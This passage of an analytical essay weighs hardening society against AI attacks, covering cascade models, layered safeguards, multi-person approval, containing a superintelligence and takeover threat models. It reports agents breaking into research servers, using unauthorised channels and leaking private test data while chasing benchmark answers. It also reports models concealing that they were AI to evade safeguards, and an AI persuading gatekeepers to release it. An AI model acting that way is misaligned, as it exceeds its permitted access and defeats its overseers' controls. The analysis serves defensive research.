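- the system is linear (twice the disturbance has twice the effect), and its properties do not change over time;
- L has at least two more poles than zeros, which means that the response fades at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies;
- L has no unstable poles, which means that no part of the loop would run away by itself without feedback.

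The closed loop must also be stable. If the second condition fails, the balance can be better than zero. For example, L(s) = (s + 1)/s² has only one more pole than zeros, and its integral is −π/2, so there is more damping than amplification. If the third condition fails, the balance is worse than zero, because the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which the unstable parts grow.

In theory, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over endless high frequencies that nobody would notice. Stein (2003), a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, explains why this fails in practice. Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. Someone balancing a stick of length ℓ on a hand, for example, must on average amplify disturbances below Ω by at least

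e^(πp/Ω), with p = √(g/ℓ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person can follow movements up to about two cycles a second. That gives a factor of about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.8 for a 25-centimetre stick, which is why short sticks are so hard to balance.

Applying this to whole societies is only an analogy. Economies are nonlinear, their properties change constantly, and nobody knows what L would be for one, so the integral doesn't prove that calming a market must make it more fragile. The integral also describes a tradeoff between slow and fast disturbances, not between small and large ones. In a linear system, a disturbance ten times as large has ten times the effect. At most, the analogy suggests that a rule designed to damp slow swings in a market may make it more sensitive to quick ones.

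### Fixed margins, firebreaks and planned fires

One answer is a rule that keeps the margin fixed as the system grows. Ren and colleagues tested such a rule in the same kind of grid simulation. At every step, the program checked the ten most serious single-line failures and strengthened any line that one of them would overload. They compared this with strengthening lines only after those lines had failed in a blackout.

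The rule led to somewhat fewer small blackouts but almost the same number of large ones. It also required about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt delivered. Checking fifty failures instead of ten hardly changed the distribution of blackout sizes. The likely reason is that the rule protects against single failures, while large cascades often involve several at once.

A rule aimed directly at propagation might work better. Dobson and colleagues suggest estimating λ from data and adding a limit on cascade risk to the grid's other operating limits. Limits on borrowing work similarly in markets. Because they are ratios, they stay equally strict as the market grows, provided regulators don't relax them after a few calm years.

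Limiting the size of compartments is more promising, because a firebreak still works when the forest behind it gets denser. Newman, Girvan and Farmer repeated the forest calculation for a forester for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad. The best design then had smaller patches in areas where lightning was rare. It eliminated fires that burn the whole forest, and the average share of the forest that survived fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%. They expect this design to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the lightning, but did not test that. They also warn that the drop in average survival could be larger in other models.

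Compartments are still subject to the levee effect. If the value inside one grows by 2% a year, M doubles in 35 years. The limit therefore has to apply to what a compartment contains, such as the number of customers on a grid island, and somebody has to divide any compartment that exceeds it. People also tend to add connections between compartments for convenience.

The third answer is to cause small failures on purpose. Foresters burn undergrowth in mild weather so that less fuel is left for the dry season. *Sand and fire* (2021) uses a model of self-organised criticality to analyse simulations and historical records, and both suggest that planned burning generally reduces the risk of destructive fires. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* reports that in simulated forests, letting more fires burn in mild years gave crews more opportunities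 to stop fires in bad years.

Kreider and colleagues also simulated crews that concentrated on intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn. As the climate became drier, the burned area doubled every 44 years under this policy, compared with every 14 years under maximum firefighting. Under most conditions, the fires were also less severe than with no firefighting.

Software companies sometimes switch off their own servers to check that their services survive, and bank regulators calculate how banks would fare in an imagined recession. These tests reveal weak points but don't fix them, whereas a planned fire removes the fuel it burns. A bank that fails the test still has to borrow less or raise more capital. Causing failures on purpose also requires that a small failure be safe, which rules it out for a contagious pathogen.

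### The measures most at risk

The argument that protection makes systems fragile again applies most strongly to measures that hide small failures and let somebody profit from the calm that follows. Trading halts are a good example, because a fund that expects a halt to stop the next crash can borrow more. Halts also already have the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt begins. Spare capacity on a power grid is also vulnerable, because an unused line earns nothing. Software that recovers from faults automatically is vulnerable too if engineers stop noticing the faults and keep adding work to the system.

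Memory-safe languages are much less prone to this problem. A program that checks every memory access keeps checking however many people use it, although its owner may trust it with more valuable data. DNA screening is also fairly safe, because legitimate customers gain nothing from weakening it. Tree partitions are somewhere in between, because growing demand can overload the few lines that connect the regions.

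Most of this evidence comes from simulated forests and grids, so extending it to markets and software takes some guesswork. The speed of the effect probably differs most. A power grid whose load grows 2% a year takes over 14 years to go from 60% to 80% of its breaking point, while an online service whose traffic doubles every year takes five months.

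## Whether hardening holds against a capable adversary

Growth erodes safety margins slowly and without anyone intending it. An adversary looks for the thinnest margin, so a system that has survived thousands of accidents may still fail the first time someone attacks it.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared random failures with targeted attacks on an early map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random, several times the real failure rate, left the average length of the shortest path between two nodes unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and at about 3% the network broke into fragments. Most nodes have only a few links, so a random failure usually hits one that hardly matters, but an attacker with a map can target the hubs.

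### Many points and several layers

Suppose a system has n leverage points, and each one independently holds against an attacker with probability p. All of them hold with probability pⁿ. For 100 points that each hold with probability 0.99, this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a system has 100 points where it could fail, each with an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable. An accident that strikes one point at random does damage 1% of the time, while an attacker who can try all 100 gets in 63% of the time. If the attacker can try only ten, the chance falls to about 10%, so the difficulty of searching still matters.

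Layering independent safeguards helps the defender because their failure probabilities multiply. If an attacker has to get past m of them at the same point, and each fails with probability q, the point fails with probability qᵐ. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time both fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The table gives the chance that every point holds.

| Leverage points | One safeguard at each | Two safeguards at each |
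|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

With 100 points, adding a second safeguard at every point raises the chance that all of them hold from 37% to 99%, while making a single point perfect raises it by less than half a percentage point.

All of this assumes that failures are independent. If so, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time should all fail together in about one attempt in 1,000. But suppose they run on the same operating system, and there is a 2% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it that defeats all three. All three then fail together about 2.1% of the time, 21 times as often, and a fourth safeguard on the same system would hardly lower that rate.

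Shared weaknesses have a more mixed effect when there are many points. If each of 100 points holds 99% of the time and they fail independently, all of them hold 37% of the time. If they run identical software and always hold or fail together, all of them hold 99% of the time, but the attacker gets all 100 in the remaining 1%. The average number of failed points is one in either case. Identical software is therefore safer if a single break-in is already a catastrophe, while varied software is safer if many simultaneous failures would be much worse than one.

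### The race between discovery and repair

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how it changes when both sides invest more. A wall along half a border achieves little because attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, going around the French fortifications of the Maginot Line. In simple models of invasions and of software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker, who can exploit more gaps, and later the defender, who has by then closed the gaps.

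A simplified version for software shows the pattern. A program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. On average, the attacker then knows

N × p × (1 − p)

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, that is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. At 0.99 it is down to one, but the attacker still has at least one usable flaw 63% of the time. The defender's advantage exists, but it arrives late.

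It also depends on the program staying the same. New features bring new flaws, and so do some repairs. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company where new flaws keep appearing and only a limited number can be repaired at a time. Its results suggest that finding flaws faster is not enough without faster repairs, fewer exposed systems and looser connections between them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) derives a sharper condition. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. A rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose attack activity grows in proportion to e^(αt), and that a flaw waits an average of 1/μ years for discovery and another 1/ν years for a patch, with exponentially distributed waiting times. By the time of the patch, activity has grown by an average factor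 of

μ/(μ − α) × ν/(ν − α),

provided α is smaller than both μ and ν. Otherwise the average is infinite. With three months for discovery (μ = 4), six months for patching (ν = 2) and α = 1, the factor is 2.7. At α = 1.9 it is 38. Finding flaws ten times faster only lowers that to 21, and the average still becomes infinite at α = 2 because patching is too slow. A few flaws that stay open for a very long time are responsible for this.

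Models of the race can also overestimate the defender. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes the defender repairs every reported flaw by the next round and that repairs last. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents do not always defend this well. In 92 of 524 test intervals in which the defender's work had stopped the original exploit, another exploit succeeded.

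Attack was not always easier than repair in the same experiments. On 209 published memory flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at slightly more repairs (175) than attacks (161), though this difference could be chance. Across five pieces of software with unpublished flaws, attack scored higher in three and repair in two. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When the defenders also had to keep their services running, the two sides showed no statistically significant difference. That result is weak evidence that attack and defense are balanced, but it counts against the view that attackers must win.

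### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, proposed in 2025 that some safeguards could work even against a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, starts from limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical things. Engineers would build protocols on these limits, add rules that keep the protocols usable, and state exactly what the attacker can do. The researchers call this a hypothesis that needs testing. They don't expect perfect protection, but they think such safeguards could make an attack slow, resource-intensive and likely to be noticed.

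In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message while an AI named AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a safeguard at each stage. They take the keys offline, put equipment inside Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals) and switch to post-quantum encryption. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message.

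The one-time pad works even if AIvan has unlimited computing power. Suppose the message is one bit, where 1 means "go" and 0 means "wait", and the key is the result of a secret coin toss. Alice sends the message unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. If AIvan intercepts a 1, either the message was 1 and the key 0, or the message was 0 and the key 1. Both keys were equally likely, so AIvan knows no more than before. For any message m and encrypted text c,

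P(m | c) = P(m).

This guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and never reused. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic. Alice and Bob also have to exchange the key safely beforehand, and AIvan can still see that they are communicating.

Other limits are less firm. Post-quantum encryption relies on the belief that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 show that such beliefs can be wrong. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mainly concerns methods that solve every case of a problem. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the particular case an attacker faces. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence may bring disproportionate rewards, so an AI need not solve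 intractable problems to outdo people.

Limits of computation can also work against the defender. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from computability theory that no procedure could reliably contain every superintelligence. But this result is also about all possible cases. A guard does not have to judge every program correctly if it can block the ones it cannot judge, although it would then block some harmless programs.

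Physics also limits prediction. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that quantum mechanics makes some of that uncertainty impossible to remove. So an AI could not plan a long chain of events in such a system in perfect detail. But it might not need to if it can watch what happens and adjust its plan.

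### Approval by several people

If AIvan cannot break the encryption, it can try to persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may not work and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They propose requiring several people to approve an action or splitting a secret among them.

One way to split a secret uses a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret, but one person learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve with more bends raises the number of people needed to three or more.

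Suppose an AI can persuade any one person with probability 0.2. If three people must independently agree, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. But if 100 sites each have such a rule, the AI succeeds at one or more of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Requiring five approvals at each site would lower this to about 3%. Detection also helps. If each site required three approvals, the AI would on average be refused at 99 of the 100 sites, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm.

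The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the approvers are independent. Colleagues trust one another, and they may all believe the same forged order or consult the same AI adviser. If a single deception has a 5% chance of convincing everybody, requiring more signatures cannot lower the risk below 5%.

AI could also do some of the checking. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* suggests having an AI examine every action in a company's systems, which human approvers could never do, and having it block the very suspicious ones and alert a second person. However, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that defensive agents are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection, and it cites research in which automated defences detected only about 62% of attacks that hid new flaws in software patches. Adding a second reviewer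 with the same detection rate would reduce the share missed from 38% to about 14% if the two made errors independently, but two copies of the same model might miss the same attacks.

### Barten's reply to the RAND hypothesis

Otto Barten, head of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, thinks the RAND researchers are too optimistic. He objects in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* that many of the proposed safeguards have already failed against people. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. A person can open a Faraday cage or give away a key. Restricting how much data an AI sends may not help if a short message is enough.

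This is a good reason not to treat these safeguards as guarantees, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that they make attacks harder. Stuxnet took exceptional skill to build, and researchers eventually discovered it, though only after it had done its damage.

Barten's objection about time is stronger. The RAND report calls for repeated and thorough re-evaluation of security, which could take years. AI models went from their first success on a weakly defended test network to beating the hardest one in about eight months. If abilities grow that fast, a safeguard may be outdated before it is in place.

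Barten also argues that a superintelligence could develop new science, as people did when they built the atomic bomb. An engineer who protected a city against every weapon known in 1900 would not have protected it against an atomic bomb. Even without new science, defenders would have to protect many things, including weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Many political leaders don't yet see the danger, so they have little reason to pay for this protection.

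Barten still wants people to try, because hardening protects against anyone's AI. A company can train its own model to behave well, but that does nothing about a model belonging to a criminal, a hostile state or a rival company. If a model's weights are public, a user can remove the training that made it safe. A hardened water supply resists attacks using any of these models. Barten considers the RAND work on persuasion the most promising part, and would be more hopeful if governments reduced the number of people with access to weapons of mass destruction and lengthened the chain of people an AI would have to convince.

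The chain of approvers would probably have to be long. Barten recalls an informal experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often, but not always, talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it. An AI that could persuade 60% of people would get past three independent approvers more than one time in five, and ten approvers would be needed to reduce its chance of success below 1%.

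### Whether defensive AI can keep up

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) made an early argument that defenders may need more than powerful AI of their own. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Byrnes argued that well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop one that was out of control, because some forms of attack are easier than the corresponding defence, the well-behaved systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Byrnes doubted that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options were extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and Byrnes thought them unlikely to happen.

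A defensive AI could stop many attacks by taking control of other people's computers, but few governments or companies would trust it enough to allow that. An AI that did so without permission would itself be out of control.

Barten and Martin (2025) argue in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* that the law constrains defending AIs more than attacking ones. An AI that works for a security company has few legal options outside its clients' servers, and one that works for the police has to wait for a crime and stay within its territory. An attacking AI can steal money, break into servers and blackmail people. However, defenders can get money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities without hiding. Which side benefits more probably depends on how quickly the attack unfolds, because legal cooperation takes time.

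Barten and Martin recommend overlapping defences, each covering the holes in the others. They also state a *single domain theorem*, that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient", but it means the weakest-point calculation applies again. If five such domains each hold independently with probability 0.9, all five hold only 59% of the time. In practice, the strength of the defence depends on which domains are sufficient, and nobody knows which ones are.

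Barten and Martin estimate that biology strongly favours offence and computer security moderately favours it. They think the balance is unclear for large-scale persuasion and, for physical defence, depends on the situation. They call these assessments speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. AI could therefore threaten humanity's survival even if developers learned to make their own systems follow instructions reliably.

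### A careless agent

An agent can be dangerous even when harm is not its goal. Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the solutions to a benchmark test. The agents also communicated through unauthorised channels, used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, and copied private test data into a public dataset.

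These agents searched for weak points because finding them helped with the task. Their failures were not random, so the reassuring figures for accidents don't apply to them. Still, an agent like this has no reason to look for the most destructive leverage point, or to attack a power grid if the answers are on a server. Layers and approvals should work well against it, particularly on the systems close to its work. The arguments about new science and takeover mostly don't apply here.

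### A human attacker with AI help

Criminals attack when they expect to profit. If an attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, it pays only against targets worth more than c/p. An attack that costs $10,000 and succeeds 10% of the time is profitable only against targets worth over $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the minimum target value falls to $1,000.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many poorly defended organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. A company that does not invest in security will not benefit from Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which investment favours the defender.

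AI also gives ordinary attackers methods that used to require experts. Such methods had already begun to spread without AI. Peterson and colleagues note that less capable attackers reused parts of Stuxnet once its workings were public. Safeguards that depend on recognising an AI user may not help much. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that several leading models evaded such safeguards by concealing that they were AI systems.

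The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack. Known defences therefore still address much of the danger if organisations adopt them. The risk of prison also deters human attackers, whom investigators have often identified from habits in their code or from reused tools. That deterrent may weaken as AI does more of the work and leaves fewer human traces.

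### A system far beyond human ability

The weakest-point calculation needs a list of leverage points and a probability for each. Nobody can supply either for a superintelligence, because the list would have to include routes that people have not thought of. If one such route is open, perfect protection everywhere else does not help. Byrnes's doubts and the single domain theorem apply most strongly to a superintelligence, and past success against human attackers is poor evidence that hardening would hold against one.

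Proved limits still apply, but each protects only what its theorem covers, and only while its assumptions hold. A one-time pad would hide Alice's message from AIvan, but it would not stop AIvan from cutting off Bob's electricity. Peterson and colleagues add that any rules meant to restrain AGIs will depend on the security of the computers that enforce them.

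## Cost, speed and proof compared with consumption caps

Companies and governments have to decide now how to limit the agents that already exist. A software company can put a spending limit on its agents in an afternoon. Replacing the control equipment in a country's substations takes years, but the new equipment also resists agents whose owners set no limit.

| | Consumption cap | World-side measure |
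|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The operator, or the company that sells access to the model | Exchanges, grid operators, software makers, DNA suppliers and owners of old equipment |
| Time to introduce | Hours to weeks | Hours for a patch, decades for some equipment |
| Cost when nothing goes wrong | Low, until the cap is tight enough to stop useful work | Almost nothing for a trading halt, very high for spare grid capacity |
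| Coverage | Only systems that somebody meters | Any system or person, but only at the places changed |
| Measuring success | Easy for consumption, hard for harm | Possible for one target, hard for a whole society |
| What a proof can cover | Total consumption | Particular failures, under stated assumptions |

### Coverage, cost and measurement

Caps require few people to agree, but they miss open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models after their release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). In July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

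A government could instead restrict anyone who uses a lot of computing power. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to risk, so such a rule would miss a growing number of dangerous systems.

When nothing goes wrong, a moderate cap often saves money, as it did in Ye and Tan's coding test. World-side measures vary much more in cost. A circuit breaker costs almost nothing when it isn't triggered, while the grid rule that Ren and colleagues simulated required about four times the line capacity. But many world-side measures are also useful without any AI. Faster patching helps stop human criminals, and a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the Iberian blackout.

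A meter can measure what an agent consumes, but nobody has a comparable instrument for a society. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is, how well it copes during a shock and how well it adapts, based on factors such as population health, emergency services and public policies. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies and AI agents and illustrates it with a case study. Such indicators describe how well prepared a society is, but not how much harm an attacker could do per dollar.

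A tester can measure that more directly for a single target by having a capable model attack it before and after hardening. If AISI rebuilt its Zero Energy network with stronger defences and the median cost of a break-in rose from $168 to $5,000, the defences would have made that attack about 30 times as expensive for that model.

The available proofs cover different parts of the inequality I ≤ G × B. Chen and colleagues' ledger guarantees B, the most an agent can consume, but not G. A verified kernel or a tree partition rules out certain failures, which removes some leverage points but leaves others, so it doesn't establish G either. Bounding impact requires both G and B, or a compartment that the effects can't escape.

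### The case for resilience

Much of the writing on this subject uses *resilience* to mean a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for resilience over restrictions on what AI companies may release. Such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. If one breakthrough makes models much cheaper to train, the protection fails everywhere at once, and the damage is greater if nobody has prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect enforcement to become more intrusive over time, for example through licences for open-weight models.

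Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and automated their testing. Nobody restricted access to computers. Tools that find some kinds of flaw at a scale no person can match have been free to download for years. Defenders benefited more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that fifteen-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites.

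Their argument about liberty applies only weakly to consumption caps, because a capped model stays available to everyone and a model banned from release does not. The argument about chokepoints applies fully, since a cap, like a ban, does not protect anyone from systems it doesn't cover.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but that is a lot to require for an approach that is supposed to be the practical option.

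*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls resilience measures "highly tractable" because they don't require slowing AI development or solving the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. It proposes that robots should stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, and that people should be able to shut down power plants by physical means that no software can block. Gruetzemacher also wants more robust supplies of food, medicine and power, so that a country could survive shutting down its own networks to stop an AI system.

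Suppose an AI system might cause a loss of $1 trillion, and that shutting down the networks it depends on would prevent the loss but cost $100 billion. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss exceeds 10%. If better preparation, such as having supplies ready, reduces the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1%, so leaders can act earlier and on weaker evidence.

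However, Gruetzemacher's claim of low political cost is mainly about automatic cut-offs, modelled on trading halts and reactor shutdowns. These cut-offs include kill switches and limits on how fast an agent may make decisions, which restrict AI systems much as caps do. Gruetzemacher expects hardening robots, power plants and similar systems to need significant resources, and doesn't know which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures may also have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. "Tractable" therefore seems to mean that few people would object, not that the work would be cheap or quick.

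### The adaptation period

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observes that the best AI systems keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping one dangerous ability out of the wrong hands therefore means watching more people every year.

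Toner would use the time before the ability spreads. An *adaptation buffer* is the period between the point when people can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and the point when it becomes widely available. If experts foresee the ability F months before the leading models have it, and freely available models follow L months after those, defenders have

F + L

months to prepare. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. With a lag of three months and no advance warning, defenders have three months. Six months' warning would triple that.

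Developers can lengthen one part by delaying open releases, and trials that measure how much a model helps a novice can lengthen the other by giving earlier warning. Toner wants defenders to use the time for work such as training staff at power and water companies, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

The buffer may still be too short. A new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, and several threats could arrive at once. Toner is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

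### Who pays for shared protection

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists resilience measures ranging from multi-factor logins to vaccine stockpiles, but its examples come from cases that did not involve AI, and such measures are still largely untested against AI. One neglected weakness can also undo work elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work.

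The Singapore agenda nevertheless made societal resilience its fourth area of research in July 2026, alongside assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues reasoned that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough. This is a good reason to try resilience, though it doesn't show that resilience works.

Reducing the world's sensitivity to AI actions is hard to fund because the benefits are spread widely. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free software library, and securing it would cost $1 million and save each of them $5,000. The total saving would be $5 million, but no company will spend $1 million to save $5,000. AI developers also have a weak incentive to pay, because they bear only part of the harm their systems may cause. The *International AI Safety Report* lists ways for governments to change these incentives,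 including tax credits, purchasing rules, advance commitments to buy defensive products, and liability for harm.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the private motive is stronger, because what matters to a company or country in the long run is the benefit of AI minus the cost of accidents and misuse. If one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to incidents, while a slower adopter gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion, the slower one ends up $10 billion ahead. This gives a bank a good reason to protect its own network, but a much weaker reason to secure a shared software library that competitors use for free.

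Governments and companies have begun to fund resilience. These are some of the main commitments from 2025 and 2026.

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million, at most £200,000 per project | Safeguarding societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| Anthropic | $35 million in credits | Securing open-source software |
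| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Helping defenders of essential services |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including AI resilience |

The largest figures may overstate actual spending on resilience. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of three initial programmes, and another, on curing diseases, will presumably take a large share. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, consists partly of subsidised access to its own models, so it may cost the company less than $1 billion. Some support has no published price, including a project funded by the American research agency DARPA to translate C code into Rust, and the access to a biology model that OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers and US government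 partners.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. OpenAI's Stargate project alone has a planned infrastructure budget of $500 billion over four years, or about $340 million a day. At that rate, the $1 billion for defenders would fund about three days of construction, and the British grants would fund less than half an hour. None of the commitments in the table is mainly for replacing old equipment in hospitals and factories.

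### How a safety case counts societal measures

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They estimate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

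Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage if one succeeds. p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The risk the assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it.

Safeguards such as refusals and account bans work by slowing attackers down. The developer pays testers to get around the safeguards and records how long it takes. If an attacker needs r answers from the assistant and evading the safeguards for all of them takes time E(r), the project takes E(r) longer and more attackers give up.

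Suppose, for example, that there are 100 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. Half of the people give up after one month and half after six. Without the assistant, the first group never succeeds and the second succeeds 1% of the time, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. With an unprotected assistant, the success rates rise to 2% and 10%, and the expected damage rises to $60 million. If evading the safeguards takes three months, the first group gives up before it can use the assistant and never succeeds. The second group has three months left to use it and succeeds 5% of the time. The expected damage is then $25 million, which is $20 million more than without the assistant.

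The societal measures that Bernardi and colleagues describe don't change how long it takes to evade safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave these measures out of their safety case but explain where they would fit in the formula. Better hospitals or backups lower D, and screening DNA orders lowers p, with or without the assistant. If such measures halved D in the example, the risk would fall from $25 million to $12.5 million, and the part the assistant adds would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

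This kind of safety case works poorly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If evading the safeguards takes two hours per request, a project of 300 requests takes 600 extra hours, which would discourage most people, but a project of three requests takes only six extra hours. The developer also needs time to respond. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after somebody found a way around every safeguard, so a promise to fix the problem within a month was sufficient. A repair that took a month would be too late to stop a harm that takes two days.

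Lowering D works equally well however few requests the attacker needs, so societal measures should matter most in these cases. But the formula needs an estimate of how much these measures lower D, and hardly anyone has the evidence to make one. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The formula gives an average, so even with good estimates its result would not be a guarantee.

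### Replacement times against AI forecasts

The protection world-side measures can give also depends on how soon they are in place. The grid figures below are rough US norms, and the other figures come from cases in earlier sections.

| Sector | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | New rules for trading halts | Weeks after the 2010 crash, about a year after the 1987 crash |
| DNA suppliers | New US screening requirements | 340 days, ending in October 2027 |
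| Software with a paid team | Rewriting one large program | 11 days to three and a half months |
| Software with billions of users | Reducing Android's memory errors through safer languages | Six years so far |
| Encryption | Moving to post-quantum methods | First half of 2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 2030 to 2035 for US agencies |
| Power grids | Delivery of a large transformer | Often two to four years |
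| Power grids | A major new transmission line | Often about ten years |

AI may advance faster than most of this work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

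Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about the model's next predictions. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

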